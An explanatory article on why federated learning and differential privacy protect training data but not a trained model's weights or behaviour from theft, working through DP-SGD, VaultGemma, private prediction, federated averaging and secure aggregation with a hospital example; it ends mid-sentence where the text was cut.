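# Why federated learning and differential privacy do not protect a trained model from being stolen

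## What a trained model is and what it means to steal one

Federated learning (FL) and differential privacy (DP) are techniques for training a machine-learning model on sensitive data, such as medical records or bank transactions, while limiting what other people can learn about those data. Engineers often combine them, and both are called privacy-preserving machine learning. They help protect the data but not the trained model, so a company can use both correctly and still have its model stolen. To see why, it helps to know what a trained model consists of and which information each technique protects.

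### Weights, training and access

A model is software that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as the probability of pneumonia. Most current models are neural networks. Their designers choose an architecture, which determines the layers of arithmetic that the input passes through and how those layers connect. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. Joseph Near and David Darais explain in *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the architecture is set before training begins, that training changes the weights until the network produces correct answers, and that the resulting weights can be written as a vector or matrix of values.

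During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs without changing the weights. A thief avoids the expense of collecting and labelling the examples and training the model. The finished model is a file, and anyone who has it and knows the architecture can run the model on their own machines without the training data. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

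Security researchers sort attackers by how much of the model they can see. An attacker with white-box access has the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers, as a customer of an online service does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data as well, and places a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. For theft, the distinction that matters is whether the attacker has the weights.

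MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a set of lecture notes, describes two cases in which different things must stay secret. In one, a cloud company sells image recognition through an online interface and wants to keep its model secret. It assumes that an attacker may submit any image, including meaningless grids of coloured pixels, and may know the architecture from a published paper. It also assumes that the attacker cannot make more than 1,000 queries an hour or spend more than $100,000 on computing, since a generic image classifier is not worth copying at that price. In the other case, a hospital trains a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care, and posts it for anyone to download, so every attacker has white-box access. The hospital must keep secret whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Differential privacy suits that problem well, and nobody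 can meaningfully steal a model that anyone may download. People use the word "privacy" for both problems, but the cloud company has the opposite one, since it must keep the model itself secret.

### A company and twenty hospitals

In some cases, both kinds of secret matter. For example, a company might want to build a diagnostic model that reads medical scans, but the twenty hospitals that hold the scans and their doctors' diagnoses will not hand over patients' records. This obstacle is common. The opening post of *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023), a series that the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) ran with NIST, uses the example of a group of banks that want a fraud detector. Privacy rules or other legal limits may forbid the banks to pool their transactions. Many organisations in this position do not share their data, so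 nobody builds the model.

The company and the hospitals therefore use federated learning. The company runs a server that sends the current shared model (the global model) to the hospitals (the clients). Each hospital trains the model further on its own scans and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. The company and the hospitals also use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise during training. Once the model is good enough, the company sells access to clinics elsewhere, which upload a scan and get back a suggested diagnosis.

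Federated learning lets the hospitals train a model together without any patient record leaving the hospital that holds it. Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one patient's record.

Both purposes concern the patients. But because the records stay where they are, the model is sent out for training, and by the end twenty other organisations have handled the model that the company plans to sell.

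### Four assets under one word

The traditional computer security term here would be "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues point out that in research on attacks against machine learning, "privacy" has come to mean the secrecy of both a model and the data behind it. They distinguish data privacy attacks from model privacy attacks. The hospital case needs a finer division, into four assets.

The training records are the scans and diagnoses in the hospitals' files. An attacker can learn something about these records without breaking into the files. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses the model to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set. That alone can be damaging. If a model was trained only on the records of people with HIV, as in an example from MIT, then learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have HIV.

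Users' queries are the scans that clinics upload once the service is running. Those patients were never in the training set, so noise added during training does not protect them. However, Nie, Dave and Lewis note in *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* that some language models train on what their users type, which may include names, places and medical conditions. In those cases, queries also become training records.

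The weights are the file itself. It holds no scans in any ordinary sense, though its numbers depend on them.

The model's behaviour is the pattern of answers it gives across scans. It needs to be considered separately from the weights because someone can reproduce it without seeing them. Two networks with entirely different weights can agree on nearly every scan, and to a clinic they would be the same product.

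These assets also have different owners. Leaked records harm patients, while a leak of the weights or the behaviour first harms the company, and the hospitals too if their contract gives them a share in the model.

The people who might go after them start from very different positions.

| Who | What they have at the outset | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| A participant (one of the hospitals) | Its own records and, during training, copies of the model | The other hospitals' records; the weights, to keep or pass on |
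| A server operator (the company, or a cloud firm that it hires) | The combined model, the hospitals' updates and later the clinics' queries | Patient records, reconstructed from updates; the queries; for a hired firm, the weights |
| A paying user (a clinic, or a rival posing as one) | Black-box access | The behaviour; sometimes facts about the training records |
| An intruder | Nothing, until a break-in succeeds | Weights, records or stored queries, whichever the break-in reaches |
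| An insider (an employee of the company or of a hospital) | Legitimate access to part of the system | Most often whatever that part contains, including the weights |

A hospital that steals the model doesn't have to break in, because the model is already on its machines. The theft is keeping or selling a copy in violation of the agreement. A paying user doesn't have to break in either. Much of the usual thinking about security is about keeping people out, so it applies only to intruders.

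### Taking the weights, or copying the behaviour

Weight theft means obtaining a copy of the weights themselves. Security people call it weight exfiltration when the thief moves the weights out of the owner's systems. That term fits an intruder or an employee of the company better than it fits a hospital that received the file from the server. In either case, the copy is exact, works immediately, and gives the thief white-box access.

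Model extraction means building a copy from the model's answers. The thief sends queries, records the replies, and trains their own model, the surrogate, on the pairs. The copy is usually approximate, but it can be exact for very simple models. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) gives the example of a linear function, whose *d* coefficients an attacker can solve for after as few as *d* unprotected answers. The two kinds of theft therefore differ in method, and usually but not always in the quality of the copy.

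Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and most of it is legitimate. AI companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories ran more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, a joint advisory from three US agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI and dated the activity back to at least late 2024. Anthropic is an injured party and the agencies have a national interest to defend, so these accusations come from one side. But the method they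 describe is black-box access on a very large scale, which doesn't require the model's weights.

Someone who steals a model can use it for free. Wang and colleagues list the customer who stops paying for the service and the competitor who sets up a rival one while avoiding most of the cost of training. In the hospital example, the competitor would be a firm that offers clinics the same diagnoses at half the price. The US agencies say the companies they accuse gain the same advantage, with shorter development times and lower spending.

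Other thieves want the copy to help them attack the original. Jagielski and Papernot, in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, call this motive reconnaissance, as opposed to theft for its own sake. They argue that a thief who wants free diagnoses is happy with a copy that is right more often than the original, while a thief on reconnaissance wants one that makes the same mistakes. With that copy, an attacker could look for small changes to a scan that flip the diagnosis, run as many trials as they like without the service seeing them, and then try the successful changes on the real service. Vassilev and colleagues also treat extraction as more often a step towards other attacks than an end in itself.

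Last, the thief gains information about the training data. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) includes a demonstration by Haim and colleagues, who rebuilt recognisable training images from only the parameters of an image classifier. Stolen weights could therefore expose patients as well as the company. Differential privacy helps as much after the theft as before it, because the noise added during training limits what the thief can infer about any one patient, but the thief still has a working diagnostic model.

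### What "protecting trained models" means

*Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a later post in the same UK and US series, was published by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the CDEI. In it, Near and Darais discuss the danger that a model memorises details of its training data and later reveals them. Their example is a language model from which researchers had extracted social security numbers. They recommend differential privacy to protect the people in the data. Although the title suggests advice on preventing model theft, the post does not discuss someone stealing the model file.

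The series' argument depends on two terms, which the earlier CDEI post defines. "Input privacy" keeps an adversary from learning anything about the inputs to the training process, which in federated learning are the updates that participants send in. It is needed because researchers have reconstructed close copies of training images from such updates. "Output privacy" keeps an adversary from learning about the training data from what the process produces. That output is the trained model, so the post's phrase technologies "that protect the trained model" refers to technologies that stop the model from leaking records. The definitions are clear, but a reader who sees only a title on a search page, or a line in a slide deck that says "trained model: protected with DP", does not see them.

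The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines input privacy and output privacy in terms of personal information. In its *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?* (PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies), input privacy means that the party doing the processing cannot see or work out the personal information that goes in, and output privacy means a lower risk that anyone can infer personal information from the result. According to the ICO, federated learning on its own provides neither, and differential privacy provides only output privacy. Nie and colleagues use "output" to mean the answers an AI system gives in use rather than the model, but they too aim to keep information about people secret.

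None of these definitions requires the weights to be secret. Secure aggregation, for example, lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any single one, and NIST presents it as a way to achieve input privacy. By design, the server still sees the new global model, which goes out to all the participants in the next round. Output privacy does not require secret weights either. Vassilev and colleagues state that differential privacy offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it is "designed to protect the training data, not the model".

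## What differential privacy guarantees, and about what

NIST's statement follows from the one-line definition of differential privacy. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that differential privacy is a definition and not an algorithm. Many algorithms can satisfy it, some more accurate than others, and anything it guarantees has to follow from the definition.

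### The definition

A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record, such as the twenty hospitals' scans with and without one scan. M is a computation that uses random numbers. When a company trains a model with differential privacy, M is the whole training run and M(D) is the set of weights it produces from dataset D. Pr is a probability over M's own random numbers. S can be any group of outcomes that an attacker might care about, such as every set of weights that rates one patient's scan as more than 90% likely to show pneumonia.

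ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. Including the scan can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and about 7.4 times as likely at ε = 2. The same limits apply to leaving it out, because the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Dwork and Roth warn that a δ of around one divided by the number of records is very dangerous, because a procedure could satisfy the definition by publishing a few people's complete records.

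Randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing or illegal behaviour, is a small example of differential privacy. Each participant tosses a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has done what the survey asks about therefore answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not answers "yes" with probability 1/4. For either answer, the larger probability is 3 times the smaller, so the method satisfies the definition with δ = 0 and e^ε = 3, which makes ε about 1.1. An observer who initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely can become at most 75% sure of either after seeing the answer.

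The noise hides each participant's true answer, but the survey can still estimate the share who are guilty. If *p* is that share, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so if 400 people out of 1,000 answer "yes", the best estimate of *p* is 30%. A study might show that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums might rise as a result. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a privacy breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker. A company that sells a diagnostic model is selling general facts of this kind, such as what pneumonia looks like on a scan. A thief wants the same facts, and a good differentially private procedure preserves as many of them as it can.

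Dwork and Roth also explain why differential privacy cannot work like encryption. An encrypted message has an intended receiver, who can read it, and an eavesdropper, who should learn nothing. In data analysis, the person who receives the result is also the one who might try to extract facts about individuals from it. Denying that person all information would make the analysis useless, so the definition does not require the output to be hidden from anyone.

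### Training with noise

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. For each example, the program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD changes what happens to the gradients:

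1. The program picks a random group of examples, giving every record the same small chance of selection, and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length is greater than a limit C, the program scales it down to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise to every number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is a setting that the company chooses.
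4. It divides the noisy sum by the group size to get an average, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
5. An accounting program adds the privacy cost of this step to the running total.

Clipping is necessary because an unusual scan can otherwise produce a gradient of any size. After clipping, no scan can shift the sum by more than C. If σ = 4, the typical noise on each number is four times the most that any one scan can contribute. But when C = 1 and the sum is averaged over 600 scans, that noise shrinks to less than 0.01, so the pattern the scans share can survive.

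The privacy guarantee the company can claim depends on the accounting. The simplest method adds up the ε values and the δ values of all the steps, which gives uselessly large totals over thousands of steps. Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter method, the moments accountant. For groups of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, it gives a total ε of about 1.26, whereas the best earlier method gave 9.34. The lower figure comes from a better proof, since both describe the same training run with the same noise.

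### One record or one patient

The protection a given ε provides depends on what counts as a record. If each scan is a record, a patient with five scans in the training set is less protected than a patient with one. Dwork and Roth show that, when δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes *k*ε for a group of *k* records. At ε = 1, including one patient's data can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.7 if the patient has one scan, and at most 148 if the patient has five. When δ is above zero, it also increases, by a factor of about 270 for the patient with five scans.

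*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls this an undesirable outcome of record-level guarantees, because the people who contribute most get the least protection. The alternative is a user-level guarantee, in which neighbouring datasets differ in everything that one person contributed. A company can achieve this by adding enough noise for the group calculation to give the guarantee it wants, or by having DP-SGD clip each person's combined contribution instead of each example's. Either method usually makes the model less accurate. "We used differential privacy with ε = 2" could therefore describe strong or rather weak protection for a patient, depending on whether the guarantee is for a person or a record.

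### Publishing the weights

None of this gives the company a reason to think that its weights are secret. The argument against that idea is short:

1. The definition compares the outputs of one procedure on two datasets that differ in one record.
2. The output can be the complete weights, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker has them.
3. Nothing that anyone does with the output afterwards can weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the training data.
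4. So a company that trains with DP-SGD and posts the weights online can claim exactly the same ε and δ as a company that trains in the same way and locks the weights in a vault.

A guarantee that holds in both cases cannot imply that the weights are secret.

Abadi and colleagues designed DP-SGD to protect the training data from an adversary who knows the training method and has the model's parameters. They had phones in mind, where storing the model on the device saves power and keeps users' inputs off the server but also lets the phone's owner inspect the model. A year later, several of the same researchers checked the method against security principles from the 1970s, including the principle that every access to sensitive data should pass through the protection mechanism. In *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017)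 concluded that this principle need not apply to a model that resists white-box attacks, because "the internals of models are not sensitive", though it still applies to the raw training data. They meant sensitive for the people in the data, but a company that spent millions on the model would consider its internals sensitive too.

Dwork and Roth prove the claim about later processing in a few lines. Let *f* be anything that someone does with the weights without consulting the training data, such as diagnosing a new scan or compressing the file. For any set S of final results, let T be the set of all weights that *f* turns into a result in S. The final result falls in S exactly when the weights fall in T, so

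Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle step is the original definition, which already covers every set of outputs, including T. The proof extends to an *f* that uses its own random numbers. DP-SGD depends on this property. As *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains, once the program has made a gradient private, it can apply it to the model because that is only further processing. Posting the weights online is the *f* that leaves them unchanged, and locking them away is an *f* that outputs nothing, so the guarantee holds in both cases. Locking the weights away reveals less than posting them, but that protection comes from the lock and would work equally well for a model the company had trained without noise.

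Making ε smaller doesn't keep the weights secret either. A training program that ignores the scans and always outputs the same set of weights satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest guarantee possible, even if anyone can look up those weights in a textbook.

NIST's statement therefore follows from what the definition covers, and no improvement to DP-SGD could change that. Vassilev and colleagues recommend differential privacy against attacks that reconstruct training records or infer membership. For model extraction, they list other measures, such as limiting users' queries and detecting suspicious ones, but warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around these measures.

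### VaultGemma

Google has done what the argument describes. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained with DP-SGD from the start, and put the weights on Hugging Face and Kaggle, two sites for downloading models. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words and word fragments. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its specialised chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each step and σ set to about 0.61. The program divides the noisy sum by the group size, so groups that large leave very little noise in each average.

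Google has published VaultGemma's weights, but the model's ε is the same as it would be if Google had deleted them when training finished.

The choice of unit matters here too. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. They add that user-level protection would be better where the developer can tell whose data is whose, which is rarely possible for text from the web. "Essentially does not know" also overstates the mathematical guarantee. At ε = 2, an attacker who starts from even odds could, in the worst case, correctly guess whether a particular sequence was in the training data up to about 88% of the time, though real attacks usually do much worse.

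### Does the noise hide the weights?

A thief who steals a model trained with DP-SGD gets the same noisy model that the company uses to sell answers, and can get the same answers from it. DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, and each later step starts from weights that earlier noise has already shifted, so no clean model exists at the end. The noise would put a thief at a disadvantage if the company trained a clean model, kept it, and added noise before anyone else saw it. Abadi and colleagues considered adding noise only to the finished weights, but rejected the idea because in general nobody can work out tightly how much those weights depend on one record. The noise would have to allow for the worst case and would ruin the model.

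The thief gets a worse model than one trained without noise. VaultGemma scores 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, Google's non-private model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma also outputs a larger share of inaccurate facts than every non-private Gemma model in the comparison. But Google's own copy has the same faults, so differential privacy makes a model less useful to a thief only to the extent that it makes the model less useful to its owner.

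A subtler version of the objection is that the random numbers make the weights impossible to predict, even for someone who has all the training data. That is true, and it would matter if thieves worked by repeating the training. A thief who copies the file has no need to predict what is in it. (Whether the noise makes a model harder to copy through its answers is a separate, experimental question.)

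### When privacy depends on a secret model

The argument assumes that the guarantee covers the weights, but in private prediction it doesn't. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) applies the guarantee to a model's answers instead, because accurate private training can require much more data than ordinary training. It notes that many organisations only answer queries and never share their model, and that this would be enough for most uses in medical diagnosis. In private prediction, the output M(D) is the record of queries and answers and does not include the weights.

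In the basic design, the company splits the scans into separate sets and trains a model on each without adding noise. When a clinic sends a scan, all the models vote, and the service adds randomness to the vote before it answers. One patient's scan can influence only one model, so it can change only one vote.

With private prediction, however, each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the company must decide in advance how many queries it will answer and divide ε among them. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) points out that a company that has trained its model with DP-SGD can answer an unlimited number of queries without further privacy loss. In the paper's tests on images of handwritten digits, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the voting method did better than private training only up to about 80 queries, and a busy clinic could send that many scans in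 a day.

Researchers have kept working on private prediction because so many commercial models are accessed through an online interface. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, argue that DP-SGD overestimates the attacker by assuming white-box access. Their system trains several language models on separate parts of the private text, again without noise, and blends their predictions with those of a public model. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, make the same argument for a related guarantee that needs less noise when the models agree. After a million tokens of output, they bound an attacker's success at guessing membership at 51.08%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. This bound is much lower than VaultGemma's 88%, but it applies only to an attacker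 who sees the output and never the weights.

If someone steals the weights, these guarantees no longer apply. The thief has models that the company trained on raw records without noise, and can examine them for as long as they like. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* that the guarantee of their own voting system, PATE, fails once an adversary has the parameters of the voting models, which they call teachers. PATE therefore keeps the teachers private and uses a limited number of their noisy votes to label public data, then trains another model, the student, on that data. The student's guarantee holds even if its weights are public. On handwritten digits, the student was 98% accurate with ε = 2.04.

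So with private prediction, the patients' privacy depends partly on the model staying secret. Differential privacy doesn't keep it secret, so the company has to do that by other means. If the model is stolen, the company loses its product and the patients lose their guarantee, which is a serious disadvantage for any organisation that isn't confident in its security. Private training reduces accuracy more in some settings, but its privacy guarantee holds even if the model is stolen.

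### What a thief can learn about patients

Differentially private training limits what a model reveals about any one record, even if the model is stolen. The thief can study the weights, run any number of queries and compare the results with any other database, and the bound stays the same. If the company had trained without noise, the thief might be able to reconstruct some of the scans, as Haim and colleagues did with the training images of a classifier. Private training therefore benefits patients substantially, but it has limits that a company should know about before it reassures anyone.

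The guarantee weakens as ε grows. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations often choose large values to keep their results accurate, and that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value, e^ε is more than 300 million, so the formal bound alone rules out very little. The real leakage may be far smaller than the bound allows, and they recommend measuring it by planting artificial records in the training data and testing whether the model reveals them.

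Repetition is another limit on the guarantee. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no case in which it reproduced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tried about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained by a similar recipe. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which treats each copy of a passage as a separate record, but it does mean the guarantee is weaker for a patient whose details appear in many documents.

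Differential privacy does not protect facts about groups either. Vassilev and colleagues cite several experiments in which it failed to stop attackers from working out properties of the whole training set, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. A hospital might well want to keep such a figure private.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the data used in differentially private training. Many developers take an existing model and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on their own sensitive records. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, since it may have memorised personal information during its earlier training. Someone who steals the model gets the weights that store any such information.

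## What federated learning keeps in place and what it sends out

Differential privacy does not limit who may hold the model's weights. Federated learning, in its usual form, gives them to every participant, because each client needs the model in order to train it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines the technique by what happens to the data and the updates, and does not restrict where the model goes in that definition.

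### One round of federated averaging

Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini (2025), in *FuSeFL*, describe federated averaging (FedAvg) as the most widely adopted way to combine clients' work. Training proceeds in rounds. In the hospital example, round *t* has five steps:

1. **Selection.** The company's server chooses the hospitals that will take part. The company holds the current weights, w_t. The hospitals hold whatever earlier versions they have kept.
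2. **Broadcast.** Each chosen hospital downloads w_t and a training program. The company and all the chosen hospitals now hold w_t.
3. **Local training.** Hospital *k* trains the model on its own n_k scans and gets new weights, w_t^k. It holds both versions.
4. **Upload.** Each hospital sends its new weights to the company, or only the difference from w_t. The company can now work out every hospital's version, while each hospital has only its own.
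5. **Averaging.** The company computes the next global model, which nobody else holds until the next broadcast:

w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_t^k

Here *n* is the total number of scans at the hospitals taking part, so a hospital with more scans has more influence. If three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans return values of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 for one weight, the new value is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.35. The server repeats this for every weight in the network. Some designers prefer a plain average because the server cannot check how many records a client has. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) uses one for this reason.

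The company loses control of the weights at step 2. It can encrypt the connection, but the hospital's software has to decrypt the weights before it can train them.

### Two thousand downloads

With 20 hospitals and 100 rounds, the company sends out its model 2,000 times. The first 20 copies are worth little because training has not started. But in round 100, every hospital downloads w_100, which is one round of training short of the finished model, w_101. Late rounds usually change a model very little, so a hospital that wants to steal the model can keep w_100. It can also keep the version it has trained further on its own scans, which may suit its patients better than the company's product does.

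Sending fewer copies doesn't help much. If the company invited five hospitals at random to each round, it would send out 500 copies, but a hospital's latest copy would on average be only about four rounds behind the final model. Some newer "one-shot" methods exchange information only once, but according to *HE-OFT* (2026), several of them still give every participant the model.

Researchers have known about this exposure since at least 2020, when Shen, Zhu and colleagues noted in *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* that every participant can access the global model. They worried mainly about what this access reveals about other clients' updates. *PriFFT* (2025) points out that the server must give clients a language model's parameters so they can fine-tune it on their own machines, and that developers are wary of this because of intellectual property and competition.

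Some forms of federated learning do not send everyone the whole model. For example, a bank and a shop in the same town may have the same customers but know different things about them. Avent and colleagues explain that the parties then usually exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of model parameters. In split learning, a related method, the client runs the first layers of the network and the server runs the rest. These designs suit particular arrangements of data, and the intermediate results can also leak information. The twenty hospitals have the same kind of scans of different patients, which is the standard case for federated averaging.

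### Hospitals and phones

Google developed federated learning for phones and uses it to train the models in its Gboard keyboard. Avent and colleagues call this the cross-device setting, and they call training between organisations the cross-silo setting. A cross-silo project typically has 2 to 100 clients, each of which may take part in every round. A cross-device project may draw on billions of phones, but only 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round, and 100,000 to 10 million take part over the whole training run. Each phone will probably take part only once.

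A phone therefore tends to receive a single version of the model, quite possibly an early one, and the app does not use that version to make predictions for the phone's owner. A hospital receives a hundred versions, including a late one. But the developer of a phone keyboard often installs the finished model on every phone anyway, so that it works quickly and offline, and then keeping the training copies secret would achieve little. The diagnostic company never needs to give anyone its finished model, because clinics send their scans to its server. Unless its contract promises the hospitals a copy, they have the weights only because they helped to train the model.

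The company does have an advantage over the keyboard developer because it knows which twenty organisations received the model and has a contract with each of them.

### What each party can see

Avent and colleagues set out the threats to a federated system in a table, arranged by the point at which an attacker gains access. In shortened form, it reads as follows:

| Point of access | Who has it | What they can see |
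|---|---|---|
| Clients | Anyone with full control of a client's machine, by design or through a break-in | Every message from the server in the rounds that the client joins, including each version of the model |
| Server | Anyone with full control of the server | Every message that clients send, in all rounds, including their updates |
| Output models | Engineers and analysts | Possibly several models from several training runs, depending on what the system's designers release to them |
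| Deployed models | The rest of the world | Answers from the final model on a partly compromised device, and its weights on a fully compromised one |

The survey distinguishes between malicious clients and servers, which may tamper with training, and "honest-but-curious" ones, which follow the protocol and only look at what they receive. Although this distinction is important for sabotage, it hardly matters for theft, because a hospital can follow the protocol fully and still copy the model file. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini assume that hospitals and banks will follow the protocol because they are subject to regulation and formal agreements, but still treat exposing the model to them as a risk.

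The table comes from a chapter about the privacy of users' data, so it treats access to the model mainly as a way to get the data. The chapter discusses model theft briefly. It suggests that protected hardware or encrypted computation could hide the weights, but warns that attackers can often reconstruct hidden weights from a model's answers.

### Masks that hide the updates

In step 4, the company can see each hospital's update, which can reveal a good deal about the scans used to compute it. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates by adding random masks that cancel out when the server sums the masked updates.

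Suppose two hospitals hold the numbers 5 and 3 and want the server to learn only the sum. They first agree on a random number, called a mask, through a key exchange that keeps it secret even though the server relays their messages. If the mask is 40, the first hospital adds it and sends 45, and the second subtracts it and sends −37. The server adds the two messages and gets 8, because the masks cancel. In a real system the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, as on a clock face, so a masked value on its own looks random. With 20 hospitals there are 190 pairs, and each hospital adds or subtracts 19 shared masks for every number in its update.

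If a hospital loses its connection halfway through, its partners' masks no longer cancel. Each hospital therefore splits its secret into pieces beforehand and gives one piece to each of the others, so that enough of them together can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But the upload might only be late, and the server could then strip off the masks and read it. The double-mask protocol, which *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) uses as the base of its system, prevents this by adding a second random mask that each hospital chooses for itself. If a hospital's upload arrived in time, the others help the server remove only this private mask, and the shared ones cancel. If a hospital dropped out, the others reveal only its shared masks, so the server never gets what it would need to unmask a single update.

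With secure aggregation, the company learns nothing about any one hospital's update beyond what the total reveals. But the total is all the company needs to compute w_{t+1}, and it sends those weights to the hospitals unmasked at the start of the next round, because they could not train on masked weights. Secure aggregation therefore does not limit what the hospitals receive from the company.

### Adding differential privacy

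The company can now add differential privacy. In the simplest version, which Avent and colleagues describe, the server clips each client's update and adds noise to the total, as DP-SGD does with gradients. With secure aggregation, the server cannot see individual updates, so each hospital clips its own and adds a small share of the noise before masking the result. The variances of these shares add up, so if the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 1, each of the 20 hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

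The privacy guarantee also depends on whose data it treats as a unit. In federated learning, two datasets usually count as neighbours if they differ only in one client's data. A phone holds one person's data, but a hospital holds data from thousands of patients, and hiding an entire hospital among only twenty takes a lot of noise. The hospitals may prefer to run DP-SGD on their own scans, with a guarantee for each patient.

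With every layer of protection switched on, each hospital starts a round by downloading the current weights, which give it a complete, working copy of the model. It trains that copy on scans that never leave the building, clips its update, adds noise and masks, and uploads the result. The company obtains a noisy total, computes the new weights and sends them out. The company sees no scans and no individual hospital's update, and the hospitals learn nothing about one another's scans except what the weights reveal, which differential privacy limits.

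Adding more noise or stronger masks would not restrict who receives the weights, because these protections only limit what someone can learn about the data or the updates. The usual privacy calculation already adds up the privacy loss from every step as though an attacker could see each version of the model, so the company can hand out all 100 versions without increasing ε.

Keeping the intermediate weights secret might also strengthen the patients' privacy guarantee. Avent and colleagues point out that an analyst who sees only the final model should learn less about the data than a client who has seen the intermediate versions. Researchers have proved a result of this kind for a simpler class of training problems, but the survey leaves open whether it holds for neural networks.

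### An eavesdropper on one client's line

An outsider might also try to steal the model by intercepting the traffic. Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, analyse an eavesdropper who uses one client's uploads to estimate that client's model. The eavesdropper intercepts each upload with some fixed probability and knows in which rounds the server selected the client, but never receives the server's broadcasts. They measure protection as the average squared distance between the client's weights and the eavesdropper's estimate, so zero means a perfect copy.

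The result depends heavily on what the client uploads. If it sends its full set of weights, as in standard federated averaging, protection eventually falls to zero however poor the eavesdropper's equipment is, because a single successful interception late in training yields a nearly final model. If the client sends only the difference between its new weights and the ones it downloaded, some protection can remain even when the eavesdropper catches every upload. Between one upload and the next, the other clients also change the global model, and the eavesdropper has to guess those changes. With perfect interception, the protection is the long-run value of

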